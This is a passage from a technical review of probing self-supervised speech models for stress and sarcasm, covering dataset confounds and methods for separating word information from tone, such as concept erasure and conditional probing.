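Words are a possible confound in MuSE as well. Yao, Papakostas and colleagues (2021), in *MUSER*, fitted a linear model to counts of word categories in the students' monologues. Words about health, food and positive feelings were among the strongest predictors of the stress label. Among the predictors that mattered for stress but not for valence or arousal, hesitations such as "er" and "hmm" were the strongest. Hesitations are arguably part of the delivery, but talk about illness or food isn't. An earlier classifier using only such word counts reached 60 percent accuracy on MuSE, and one using hand-crafted acoustic features reached 67 percent.

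*Automatic analysis of speech representations to assess psychological distress* (Fernández-Velasco, Moreno-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings from an earlier multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model with hand-crafted features on clinical interviews with 125 people. The interviews were labelled for symptoms of conditions such as depression, which may persist for months, so a good score wouldn't show that a model detects stress at a particular moment.

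The maritime recordings come closest to measuring that strain, because the labels change every ten seconds and don't depend on anyone's judgement of the voice. But when the simulator produces an engine failure, the crew will talk about the engine, so a classifier could predict the stress level partly from their words. A text-only baseline on the simulator transcripts would show how much the words contribute.

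## Can sarcasm be read from speech representations?

On the most widely used sarcasm corpus, small probes on frozen features reach F1 scores of around 70 percent, but it is much less clear that they do so by detecting a sarcastic tone. Sarcasm often lies in a mismatch between words and delivery. "What a lovely surprise" is a thank-you in a warm voice but a complaint in a flat one, so a probe may need to combine the words with the tone. Most of the corpus's recordings also come from television comedy, where a probe can use the character, the audience's laughter or the length of the clip to predict the label.

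### Why a linear probe can miss a mismatch

Suppose a clip's features contain one number for the words, *w*, which is +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones, and one for the tone, *t*, which is +1 for warm and −1 for cold. If sarcasm is simply a mismatch between the two, then positive words in a cold tone and negative words in a warm tone are sarcastic, and the other two combinations are not.

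| | Warm tone (*t* = +1) | Cold tone (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a genius" (*w* = +1) | Sincere | Sarcastic |
| "You're an idiot" (*w* = −1) | Sarcastic (an affectionate insult) | Sincere |

A linear probe computes a score and answers "sarcastic" when it is above zero:

$$s = aw + bt + c$$

The two sarcastic cases score *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, and the two sincere cases score *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to 2*c*. To label all four cases correctly, the probe would need 2*c* to be both positive and negative, so it gets at least one wrong whatever its weights. A linear probe could still read *w* alone or *t* alone perfectly from the same features. A probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem by computing the product *wt*, which is −1 in both sarcastic cases and +1 in both sincere ones. The speech model might also compute something like this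 product in one of its layers, which would let a linear probe succeed, but training it to predict hidden frames does little to encourage this.

Real recordings may be easier to classify than this, because people use friendly words to mock more often than they use insults to show affection. If a corpus contains no affectionate insults, the score *w* − *t* − 1 is +1 for the remaining sarcastic case and −1 for both sincere ones, so a linear probe can classify every case correctly. Speakers may also have a recognisable mocking tone, which would be enough on its own. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the features don't represent a mismatch, and fail even if they encode both the words and the tone.

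### The sitcom corpora

The standard corpus is MUStARD, introduced in *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika et al., 2019). Its clips come from *Friends*, *The Golden Girls*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *Sarcasmaholics Anonymous*. Castro and colleagues searched YouTube for phrases such as "Chandler sarcasm", took 400 more clips from MELD to supply non-sarcastic speech, and cut up episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* with software that detects audience laughter. Two graduate students labelled the clips, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. They labelled 345 of the 6,365 clips sarcastic. Castro and colleagues added an equal number of non-sarcastic clips, for a total of 690 averaging about five seconds each.

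The classifiers were tested in two ways. The speaker-dependent set-up divides the clips into five random folds, so the same characters appear in the training and test sets. The speaker-independent set-up uses *Friends* for testing and the other three sources for training. Researchers still use both, for example in *MuVaC* (2026).

*A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (Ray, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended MUStARD to 1,202 clips, half of them sarcastic, to create MUStARD++. In this paper, "speaker-independent" means only that the classifier doesn't receive the speaker's name. The same voice, such as Sheldon's, can still appear in both training and test data, so the speaker-independent scores don't show how well a classifier handles new speakers.

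Ray and colleagues also sorted the 601 sarcastic clips by which cue revealed the sarcasm. Their annotators read the line first, then the preceding dialogue, and only then watched the video. The line alone was enough in 87 clips, and another 333 also required the dialogue. Only 178 (30 percent) depended on the voice or the face. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Trade-off between Prosodic and Semantic Cues in Conveying Sarcasm*, set aside 44 of those because only the picture revealed the sarcasm. That leaves 134 clips, 22 percent of the sarcastic ones, in which the voice was the deciding cue, though it may have contributed in the others. The annotators did not label any clip's implied emotion as "happy" or "neutral", so affectionate insults are probably rare or missing.

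Li and colleagues then compared the same phrases spoken by the same character with and without sarcasm, using 114 key phrases from sarcastic lines in *The Big Bang Theory* and 247 neutral uses. One example is "privilege" in a line that pretends to admire someone's mind. When the sarcasm depended on the voice, the phrases were 7.4 decibels louder than the neutral versions and slightly longer, with some sign of a lower pitch. When the words already made the sarcasm obvious, the differences weren't significant. They describe this as a trade-off in which speakers mark sarcasm less strongly with their voices if the words convey it. This result follows partly from the design, because annotators had chosen the clips in the first group for their non-verbal cues. Still, the comparison controls for both word and speaker, and it suggests that a probe that relies on tone will miss much of the sarcasm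 that is obvious from the words.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) reviews studies in which listeners recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes before hearing the sarcastic word. But the tone varies, and studies of English disagree on whether sarcasm raises or lowers pitch. In MUStARD++, Chen and colleagues found that sarcastic clips had a higher peak loudness (by 0.47 standard deviations), a lower median pitch (0.40) and a longer duration (0.32). These differences are modest. If peak loudness follows a bell curve in both groups, a random sarcastic clip is louder at its peak than a random sincere one about 63 percent of the time. In 2,705 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy, the strongest cues were longer pauses (0.80) and more rises and falls in pitch (0.74), while average pitch mattered little.

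### Fifteen models on MUStARD

Lin and colleagues ran the main test of frozen self-supervised features on sarcasm as part of the SUPERB-prosody benchmark. For each of 15 models, they trained a linear probe on a learned mixture of the layers, using the speaker-dependent set-up with five folds. All the models except Mockingjay, wav2vec and vq-wav2vec beat filterbank features. DistilHuBERT, HuBERT and WavLM also beat the best earlier audio-only system.

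Every acoustic system, including the one on filterbanks, did better than a text-only baseline, and Lin and colleagues conclude that sarcasm detection needs acoustic information beyond the words. But the baseline was probably weak, because it was the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned in full on about 550 clips, which is very little data for a network of that size. Castro and colleagues instead kept a language model frozen and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that suits small datasets. Text and audio then tied on the same corpus, at 64.6 each. On MUStARD++, Ray and colleagues got 67.7 from text and 63.6 from audio. Whether audio outperforms text on sarcasm therefore seems to depend on how researchers train the text model.

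Lin and colleagues also tested which layers matter by joining the vectors from three layers of a model end to end and giving them to the probe. One combination used the two lowest layers and the layer that contributed most in the earlier mixture, which was layer 12 for sarcasm. The other used that layer and two close to it. They ran the same comparison on two other tasks: judging whether a recorded presentation is persuasive, in the POM corpus, and telling negative from non-negative sentiment, in the CMU-MOSEI corpus.

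| Task and model | Two lowest layers + best layer | Best layer + two nearby layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (F1), wav2vec 2.0 Base | 70.6 | 66.3 |
| Sarcasm (F1), HuBERT Base | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Persuasiveness (accuracy), wav2vec 2.0 Base | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Persuasiveness (accuracy), HuBERT Base | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Sentiment (accuracy), wav2vec 2.0 Base | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Sentiment (accuracy), HuBERT Base | 75.2 | 76.2 |

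Adding the lowest layers helped on sarcasm but not on sentiment, where layer 8 did best. This fits the idea that sentiment depends mostly on the words, which the upper layers represent well, while sarcasm also depends on the sound. Persuasiveness falls between the two. All 15 models beat filterbanks on it, but only APC, VQ-APC, vq-wav2vec and HuBERT matched or beat the text baseline.

The gain on sarcasm could also come from the extra layers helping the probe identify characters such as Chandler. The lower layers also encode the speaker's voice and the recording conditions, and the same characters appear in training and test.

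The scores are also imprecise. With 690 clips, an accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so HuBERT's two-point gain could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues tried five learning rates and reported the best result, which may have raised the scores slightly. They also don't say which version of F1 they used. If it counts only the sarcastic class, always answering "sarcastic" would score higher than wav2vec 2.0 with its upper layers. If it averages over both classes, as in Castro and colleagues' work, all the probes score far above that baseline.

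### Characters, laughter and clip length

Some characters are sarcastic much more often than others. Dorothy from *The Golden Girls* is sarcastic in all her MUStARD clips, so a probe that recognises her voice can label them all correctly. Castro and colleagues found signs of this in their best speaker-dependent classifier. It didn't receive the speaker's name, but its correct answers for each major character followed that character's share of sarcastic lines.

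Comparing the two set-ups gives some idea of how much familiar characters help. The classifiers were support vector machines, the audio features were hand-crafted descriptions of the spectrum, and the scores are weighted F1.

| Input | Random folds, shared characters | Trained on other shows, tested on *Friends* |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Video | 67.4 | 53.6 |
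| Text and audio | 66.2 | 63.1 |
| Always the same answer | 33.3 | 41.7 |

Video lost almost 14 points, presumably because the classifier had learned what particular actors or sets look like. Audio lost only two, which gives some support to the claim that the voice carries sarcasm. But self-supervised features might lose more, because they identify speakers better than acoustic measurements do. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the later studies of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM on MUStARD++ tested on *Friends*, so the size of the drop for self-supervised probes is unknown.

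Audience laughter is another cue a probe could detect, since sitcom audiences may laugh more or sooner after a sarcastic line. Castro and colleagues filtered out background noise before computing their audio features, but Lin and colleagues don't mention doing so. Laughter may also hurt performance. Bhosale, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023), in *Sarcasm in Sight and Sound*, tested wav2vec 2.0 features on MUStARD++ with random folds and got an F1 of 64.9, against 63.6 for spectral features and 67.7 for text. They attribute text's lead over audio mainly to the background laughter, since wav2vec 2.0 was trained on clean speech. Further training on emotion labels raised the audio score to 65.7. One could separate the two effects by giving a probe only the audio after the last word.

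The recordings could also differ in quality. Many of the *Friends* clips that Castro and colleagues collected as sarcastic came from YouTube, while the ones they collected as non-sarcastic came from MELD. If the two sources compressed the sound differently, a probe could use that difference to separate the clips without detecting sarcasm. Nobody seems to have checked this.

Clip length is the best-documented problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CLASH* that sarcastic clips in MUStARD last 5.77 seconds on average and non-sarcastic ones 4.45. Duration alone gives an AUROC of 0.660. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random sarcastic clip higher than a random non-sarcastic one, so 0.5 is guessing. Slow speech is a real marker of sarcasm, but a clip can also be longer because the sentence is longer or because of where someone cut it.

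### Taking away the words or the tone

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a sarcasm probe uses. They averaged the last layer of frozen WavLM Large over each clip and trained a logistic regression on CMMA, a corpus of Mandarin conversations in which 11.4 percent of utterances are sarcastic. They then tested it on altered recordings from CMMA and MUStARD. To weaken the tone of voice, they flattened the pitch and loudness, though for Mandarin they only halved the pitch movement, because pitch distinguishes words in that language. To garble the words, they kept the pitch but replaced the changing shape of the spectrum with a fixed one.

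| Speech given to the WavLM probe | AUROC, Mandarin (CMMA) | AUROC, English (MUStARD) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .584 | .612 |
| Words kept, tone flattened | .521 | .571 |
| Tone kept, words garbled | .499 | .568 |
| Both altered | .502 | .442 |

On the original English clips, the probe does worse than clip length alone. The probe was trained on Mandarin, so the English test changes the speakers, language and recording conditions at once, and its score of 0.612 may understate what WavLM's features contain. The probe also uses only the last layer, which is often a poor choice for detecting delivery.

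A probe that detects a mismatch between tone and words should benefit from the tone only when it also has the words. This holds in the Mandarin results, where the natural tone adds .063 when the words are intact (.584 − .521) and nothing when they are garbled (.499 − .502). In English, the tone adds more when the words are garbled (.126) than when they are intact (.041), as if tone and words were partly interchangeable. These differences are small, and Sun and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for them.

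The probe had never trained on processed speech, and its scores separated original clips from those with both alterations (AUROC .818), so some of the drop in performance may come from the odd sound of the altered recordings. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate cues perfectly.

New recordings would avoid this difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Sarcastic Speech*, gave a speech synthesiser semantic cues from a language model fine-tuned to pick up markers of sarcasm and prosodic cues from recordings of sarcastic speech. These cues made the speech sound more sarcastic to listeners. A researcher could use a similar synthesiser to fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section, with one voice and no audience, and then check whether a linear probe fails where a probe with a hidden layer succeeds.

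### A model built around incongruity

The highest audio-only scores come from Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *ProSarc*. Their system isn't strictly a probe, because they also trained the last two transformer layers of the speech model. One branch represents the clip's overall emotional level with ten summary numbers, such as average pitch and variation in energy. The other runs the speech model's frames through a recurrent network and an attention layer to follow changes over time. A small network compares the two branches and produces an "incongruity score" between 0 and 1, which sets each branch's weight in the final answer.

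ProSarc has an F1 of 77.0 on MUStARD and 75.3 on MUStARD++ with WavLM Large. On MUStARD++, it scored 71.6 with HuBERT Large, but only 49.8 to 55.6 with HuBERT Base, WavLM Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, close to the 50.0 of random guessing. Yet Lin and colleagues scored 70 or more on the smaller MUStARD with a linear probe on frozen HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base. The base models' low scores in ProSarc therefore probably come from training a large network on about a thousand clips, not from a lack of information in the features.

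Singh and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. F1 on MUStARD++ fell from 70.8 to 67.7 without the incongruity component, to 68.4 without the summary branch, and to 69.3 without the component that tracks changes over time. The complete system scored 75.3 in the main experiment, so the gap between its two results is larger than any of these drops. In a separate, more convincing comparison over ten training runs with different random seeds, the version with incongruity modelling scored higher every time, by 3.1 points on average.

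These experiments show that the component helps, but not that it detects incongruity. Its score averages 0.62 for sarcastic clips and 0.42 for the others, but the network learned only from sarcasm labels, so any internal score that helped predict the label could show the same pattern. The score is also meant to measure incongruity between local and overall tone, not between tone and words. Singh and colleagues never flattened the pitch or changed the words, so we don't know which cues produced the 75.3. They used five random folds and don't mention holding out characters.

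ProSarc places the decisive moment about 68 percent of the way through a sarcastic clip on average, compared with 46 percent for a non-sarcastic one. Singh and colleagues link the later moment to the peak of sarcastic delivery, since an annotator who watched 50 of the clips put the peak at 65 percent on average. Audience laughter would also come late in a clip, and they don't mention removing it.

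### Podcasts labelled from transcripts

Sarcasm outside television is harder to collect. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PodSarc, a dataset of 11,024 segments, about 29 hours in total, cut from 30 episodes of the *Overly Sarcastic Podcast*. Two language models, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, labelled every segment from its transcript. They disagreed on 2,884 segments, and two doctoral students in phonetics listened to those. In the final dataset, 4,026 segments were labelled sarcastic.

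The two language models labelled the other 8,140 segments, 74 percent of the corpus, without the audio. If a host says something bland in a mocking tone, both models are likely to label it sincere, and that label is kept. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MUStARD++, it reached an F1 of 67.5 against the human labels, so its judgements are only roughly right even there.

Such labels favour the words over the voice. On three hand-annotated test episodes, a classifier on the transcripts had an F1 of 72.5, one on hand-crafted audio features had 61.6, and the combination had 73.6. The one-point gain from adding audio could mean that podcast hosts mark sarcasm weakly in their voices, but a classifier trained on labels that mostly ignore the voice would learn little about it anyway. ProSarc scored 62.9 on a balanced sample of 1,000 segments, 12 points lower than on MUStARD++. Singh and colleagues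 attribute the drop to noise and subtler delivery, but the labels are an equally good explanation.

The test on MuSaG, a German corpus of 213 YouTube clips, is too small to settle much. The F1 was 65.6, with a confidence interval from 44.5 to 86.7.

### Do people agree on what is sarcastic?

People agree moderately at best in most of these corpora. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

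| Corpus | What the annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MUStARD, *The Big Bang Theory* | Video | 0.15, then 0.23 after discussion |
| MUStARD, other sources | Video | 0.59 |
| MUStARD++ | Transcript, then video | 0.60 |
| New clips from *House*, added by Bhosale and colleagues | Video | 0.74 |
| PodSarc, disputed segments only | Audio and transcript | 0.58 |
| 50 clips on which ProSarc was least certain | Audio only | 0.34 |

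The kappa of 0.15 understates how often the annotators agreed. Both called 98 percent of the *Big Bang Theory* clips non-sarcastic, so they nearly always gave the same label, but kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance when almost every clip has the same label. The low value does reflect that they rarely picked the same clips as sarcastic.

The last row is the only one in which people heard the sound without seeing faces or reading a transcript. Singh and colleagues had two people label the 50 clips from audio, and the two listeners agreed on 34. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary clips, since these were the hardest for the model. In 12 clips, neither listener heard sarcasm, but a third person who watched the video marked some. Singh and colleagues treat these 12 as sarcasm that no audio system could detect. However, the third person's task may have encouraged finding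 sarcasm, because it was to mark where the sarcasm begins, peaks and ends, and this person found some in all 50 clips.

The MUStARD labels therefore include some sarcasm that can only be seen. Bhosale and colleagues found that sarcasm conveyed by voice or gesture was the hardest kind to detect, even for a system that combined text, audio and video. The system identified 48 percent of these clips, compared with about 70 percent of clips where the words or the preceding dialogue revealed the sarcasm.

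## How can the words be removed from the representation itself?

Researchers can leave the recording unchanged and remove information about the words from the speech model's vectors. This avoids a problem with garbling the words or having a neutral voice read the transcript, which both change the sound, so a probe may fail only because the new sound is unfamiliar. In ordinary speech, however, people tend to say angry things in an angry voice, so a method that removes everything associated with the words also removes some information about the voice.

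### Subtracting what the transcript predicts

Al Ahbabi, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Speech Embeddings for Tone Classification*, had one synthetic voice speak 132 sentences in 12 tones, such as formal, promotional, meditative and furious. That gave 1,584 clips. They computed two vectors for each clip: a speech embedding *E*ₛ from a frozen speech model, and a text embedding *E*ₜ from an OpenAI model that received only the transcript. Then they fitted a linear regression that predicts the first from the second:

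$$E_s = W E_t + b + R$$

Ridge regression fits the matrix *W* and the vector *b* to make the residual *R* small, with a penalty on large weights. *R* is the part of the speech embedding that the transcript doesn't predict, and the tone classifier receives only *R*. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on *R* and on the raw speech embedding. A random forest combines many decision trees, so unlike logistic regression it can use nonlinear patterns.

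| Speech model and sentences | Logistic regression, raw → residual | Random forest, raw → residual |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, all sentences | 89 → 94 | 80 → 92 |
| HuBERT, 52 business sentences | 32 → 87 | 7 → 86 |
| HuBERT, 80 conversational sentences | 45 → 79 | 11 → 76 |
| WavLM, 52 business sentences | 83 → 98 | 49 → 100 |
| WavLM, 80 conversational sentences | 74 → 95 | 42 → 94 |

A classifier given only the text embeddings had an accuracy of 0.00. Guessing among 12 tones would be right 8.3 percent of the time, so something made the classifier consistently predict the wrong tone.

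The likely reason is how the clips were divided. Suppose a random fifth of them went into the test set. Of the 12 clips of "The invoice is due on Monday", ten might land in the training set and two, the furious and the meditative ones, in the test set. All 12 have the same text embedding, so the classifier learns from the training clips that this text goes with any of ten tones but never with furious or meditative. It then misclassifies the furious clip as one of those ten. The same happens with every test clip, because the training set never contains that sentence in that tone. The classifier even ranks the correct tone below most others, which fits the reported AUROC of 0.12, where 0.5 is chance level.

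If the split had held out whole sentences for testing, every training sentence would appear in all 12 tones. The classifier could then learn nothing about tone from the text, and would score about 8.3 percent, with an AUROC of 0.5. Al Ahbabi and colleagues don't describe their split, but the 0.00 is hard to explain unless copies of the same sentence appear in both the training and test sets.

Such a split also hurts a probe on raw speech features, since these represent the words too. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) explains that a classifier that relies partly on the words makes mistakes when the test set pairs a text with a class it never had in training. The random forest on raw HuBERT features was right 7 percent of the time on business sentences, slightly worse than guessing, as one would expect if it mostly recognised the sentence. Part of the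 jump from 32 to 87 percent therefore probably comes from removing a cue that this split made misleading. On new sentences, the raw features might do better and the gain be smaller.

Computing the residual also requires the transcript. Knowing the sentence helps a classifier in the same way that knowing the speaker does. A sentence full of open vowels may be loud in any tone, so subtracting its usual loudness makes the remaining loudness easier to interpret. The 87 percent therefore reflects information from both HuBERT's features and the transcript.

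The text embeddings have 1,536 dimensions and the dataset has only 132 different sentences, so the regression can predict each sentence's mean speech vector. Apart from the effect of the penalty, *R* is then the clip's vector minus the mean for its sentence.

The method would work less well on a small corpus of free speech, where almost every sentence occurs once. The regression could then reproduce each clip's vector exactly, removing the tone along with the words and leaving a residual of zero. A strong penalty prevents this, but then the regression removes only what sentences with similar text embeddings have in common. Those embeddings mostly represent meaning, so "The parcel is late" and "The delivery hasn't come" would have similar ones even though they consist of different speech sounds. The residual would keep much of that difference in sound.

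Al Ahbabi and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the residual retains only paralinguistic information. Their evidence that the words are gone is a set of two-dimensional plots in which the tones separate better than before. A more direct check would be to train a second probe to identify the sentence from *R*.

### Subtracting the sentence's average

In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) subtract each sentence's mean representation, then test the classifier on a sentence left out of its training. They studied GLM-4-Voice, a language model that takes in and produces both text and speech. The method would also work on a self-supervised speech model like HuBERT.

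Researchers asked GLM-4-Voice to say eight sentences, such as "The museum opens at nine o'clock tomorrow", in 80 different ways. The requests covered 12 families of delivery, including pitch, pace, emotion and attitude. Of the 640 combinations, 590 gave usable speech. The researchers then fed each usable recording back into the model with a fixed instruction to attend to the delivery, and averaged some of the model's internal vectors over the audio. This gave one long vector *h*(*x*, *a*) for each usable combination of sentence *x* and delivery *a*.

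To see what subtracting the mean does, write the vector as a sum of three parts:

$$h(x, a) = u_x + v_a + w_{x,a}$$

Here *u* depends only on the sentence and *v* only on the delivery, while *w* is their interaction, meaning whatever a delivery does differently in this particular sentence. The mean over all deliveries of sentence *x* is *u*ₓ + *v̄* + *w̄*ₓ, where a bar marks an average over deliveries. Subtracting it leaves

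$$\tilde{h}(x, a) = (v_a - \bar{v}) + (w_{x,a} - \bar{w}_x)$$

The sentence offset *u*ₓ has vanished exactly, however large it was, but the interaction remains.

For example, suppose one feature roughly tracks loudness. The museum sentence has an offset of 5 and a sentence about tea has an offset of 9. Shouting adds 2 and whispering subtracts 2. The museum sentence scores 7 when shouted and 3 when whispered, and the tea sentence scores 11 and 7. A raw value of 7 could therefore be a shout or a whisper. After centring, every shout is +2 and every whisper is −2.

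Now suppose the delivery has twice the effect on the tea sentence, so that its scores are 13 and 5. After centring they are +4 and −4, while the museum sentence still has +2 and −2. Both sentences average zero, so a linear probe can't tell them apart, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because only the tea sentence has scores of +4 or −4.

Such interactions are common in real speech, because speakers can lengthen only some sounds and pause only at certain points in a sentence. They are presumably why Cassini and colleagues could still read word identity from HuBERT's paired-word residuals.

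For their main test, Liu and colleagues reduced the centred vectors to 16 dimensions and removed the directions along which the sentences' average vectors differed. They averaged the vectors for each delivery over seven sentences, then assigned every clip of the eighth sentence to the delivery whose average pointed in the most similar direction. This identified the exact delivery requested for 56 of the 590 clips, or 9.5 percent. When they shuffled the labels within each sentence, accuracy averaged 1.25 percent, and none of 1,000 shuffles reached the real score. So some of the information about delivery in the vectors carries over from sentence to sentence.

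The 9.5 percent accuracy is low partly because of the labels. Some are near-synonyms, such as "stress on 'must'" and "heavy stress on 'must'". Fifteen of the 80 requests ask for stress on, or a pause after, specific words that appear in none of the eight sentences. Nobody listened to check whether the model had produced the requested delivery. In a smaller experiment with six styles and ten debt-negotiation scenarios, the median accuracy was 85.0 percent, against 16.7 percent for guessing.

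Removing the sentence-related directions may have lowered the number of clips identified, which fell from 69 with the centred vectors to 56 after the reduction. The drop could also have come from keeping only 16 dimensions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The reduction did make clips with the same delivery more alike across sentences, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.152 to 0.285.

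The test is also less strict than it sounds. Liu and colleagues chose the 16 dimensions using all eight sentences, including the held-out one, and they centred the held-out sentence by subtracting the mean of its own clips, about 74 on average. They acknowledge both points. Because centring needs many versions of the same sentence, the method can't process a single new recording. Missing versions can also skew the results. If a sentence lacks its shouted clips, its mean is too quiet, and its other clips all look louder than they should.

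Both experiments use every sentence in nearly every tone, so the words carry almost no information about the label that a probe on the raw features could use. Subtraction helps there by removing variation that interferes with the probe. It protects against a confound only when words and tone are correlated, and corpora with that correlation rarely contain the same sentence in many deliveries.

### Deleting the directions that reveal the words

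Concept erasure starts from vectors labeled for an unwanted property, finds the directions that reveal that property, and deletes them. It doesn't need repeated sentences, and the resulting formula also applies to new recordings without labels.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then removes the direction it uses. For a property with two classes, this is the same projection that Liu, Tang and Goldwater used to delete speaker directions. Because the same information often lies along many directions, the researcher then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removes the difference between the mean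 vectors of the two classes, could protect against linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP. Once linear classifiers fail, further rounds of INLP have about the same effect as deleting random directions.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the means matter. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. One half of the proof is short. For any loss ℓ that is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at that class's mean:

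$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wx + b,\ z) \mid z\big] \;\geq\; \ell\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] + b,\ z\big)$$

If all the class means are equal, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every clip the same answer, so no *W* can do better. LEACE finds the smallest change to the vectors that makes the means equal. It rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling.

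Subtracting each sentence's mean also makes all the sentence means equal, so centring is a form of concept erasure in which the concept is the sentence. This is why a linear probe could no longer tell the two sentences apart in the loudness example. Centring doesn't guarantee this for probes with hidden layers.

LEACE can remove too much when applied to words, because with *k* classes it can remove up to *k* − 1 directions. Erasing 39 phones (speech sounds) removes at most 38 of HuBERT Base's 768 dimensions. Erasing the identity of several thousand words could remove all 768, which would leave the same vector for every frame. Researchers therefore have to erase something coarser, such as phones, and hope that this also removes the word information.

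Naowarat and colleagues tested this on layer 11 of HuBERT. They estimated the phone directions from five hours of audiobook speech, then trained and tested a linear probe on other speakers. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the probe identified the phone.

| Directions removed from HuBERT | Phone accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8 |
| Those used by one trained linear probe | 85.6 |
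| Those found by LEACE | 29.6 |
| Always guessing the most common phone | 7.8 |

Removing the directions that one successful probe used erased little of the phone information, which shows how redundant that information is. LEACE erased much more, and speaker identification fell only from 79.9 to 78.8 percent. But phone accuracy remained almost four times the baseline, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In text-model studies, researchers had often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same data, which makes the erasure look perfect. A study of emotion would need separate data for the eraser, the probe and the test.

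Naowarat and colleagues didn't probe for emotion. A high emotion score after erasing the phones would be hard to interpret, because a phone accuracy of 29.6 percent on single frames may still be enough to recognise some emotional words over a whole clip. Running the same probe on speech resynthesised in a neutral voice would show whether it still responds to words.

### Training two separate codes

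Another method splits the features into two parts. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, trained a small network to compress each frame's vector from a frozen speech model into a short code *z*. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{information}}$$

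where the first term penalises errors on a task and the second penalises the code for retaining information about the original vector. The constant β sets the balance, and it rises gradually from 0.1 to 1 during training. In the first stage the task is transcription, so the code should keep the words and drop everything else. In the second stage, a new code is trained to help predict emotion while the predictor also has access to the first code. Repeating the words would incur the penalty without improving the prediction, so the second code should keep only the useful acoustic features.

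The separation worked well by their tests. Probes on the textual code predicted pitch, loudness, gender and speaker at chance level, and the acoustic code was useless for transcription. When they removed the information penalty, the two codes overlapped. Accuracy at recognizing four emotions stayed about the same with HuBERT Base (62 percent from the original features and 63 percent from the two codes) and rose from 62 to 66 percent with wav2vec 2.0 Large.

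The method has limits as a test of what frozen features contain. The textual code can be a poor record of what people said. With HuBERT Base, its word error rate was 41 percent, only slightly below the 45 percent for the original features. The compressing network also has over a million weights and trains on the emotion labels, so it is a large probe. The order of the stages also affects how much of the prediction is attributed to each code. If both the words and the voice signal anger, the textual code already covers part of the prediction, so training gives the acoustic code less incentive to represent the anger in the voice.

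### Measuring what the speech adds to the text

Instead of changing the vectors, researchers can change the comparison. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes. The first receives baseline features *B* joined end to end with the representation φ(*X*), and the second receives *B* joined with zeros. For speech, *B* could be a language model's vector for the transcript and φ(*X*) HuBERT's vector for the clip. The difference in cross-entropy is the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline:

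$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

As before, 𝒱 is the family of allowed probes. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of angry and calm clips, so that the label has an entropy of 1.00 bit, and the probes give these invented results:

| Input to the probe | Cross-entropy (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 |
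| Transcript | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Speech | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transcript and speech | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Speech alone provides 0.50 bits, but only 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 bits beyond what the transcript provides. The other 0.25 bits are also in the transcript.

Most studies with a text-only baseline compare the two scores. Here, subtracting them gives 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 bits. This is lower than 0.25 because the transcript contains 0.05 bits that the speech probe misses, and the subtraction also takes those bits off the speech score.

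The error can be much larger. A layer could lose the words completely but still carry 0.20 bits about the tone, none of which overlaps with the transcript. The simple comparison subtracts the transcript's 0.30 bits and gives 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 bits, as if the layer added nothing. Conditional probing gives the correct 0.20 bits. Under the simple comparison, a speech model layer that specialises in delivery would look worse than a text baseline on almost any corpus of free speech.

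Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in RoBERTa, a text model. Part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers when they compared each layer's score with the input layer's. But when they also gave the probe the input layer, they found that the information the input layer lacked persisted much deeper into the network. Similarly, a fall in emotion accuracy towards the top of HuBERT could reflect a loss of cues from the voice, the words or both, and conditional probing of each layer would help to distinguish these.

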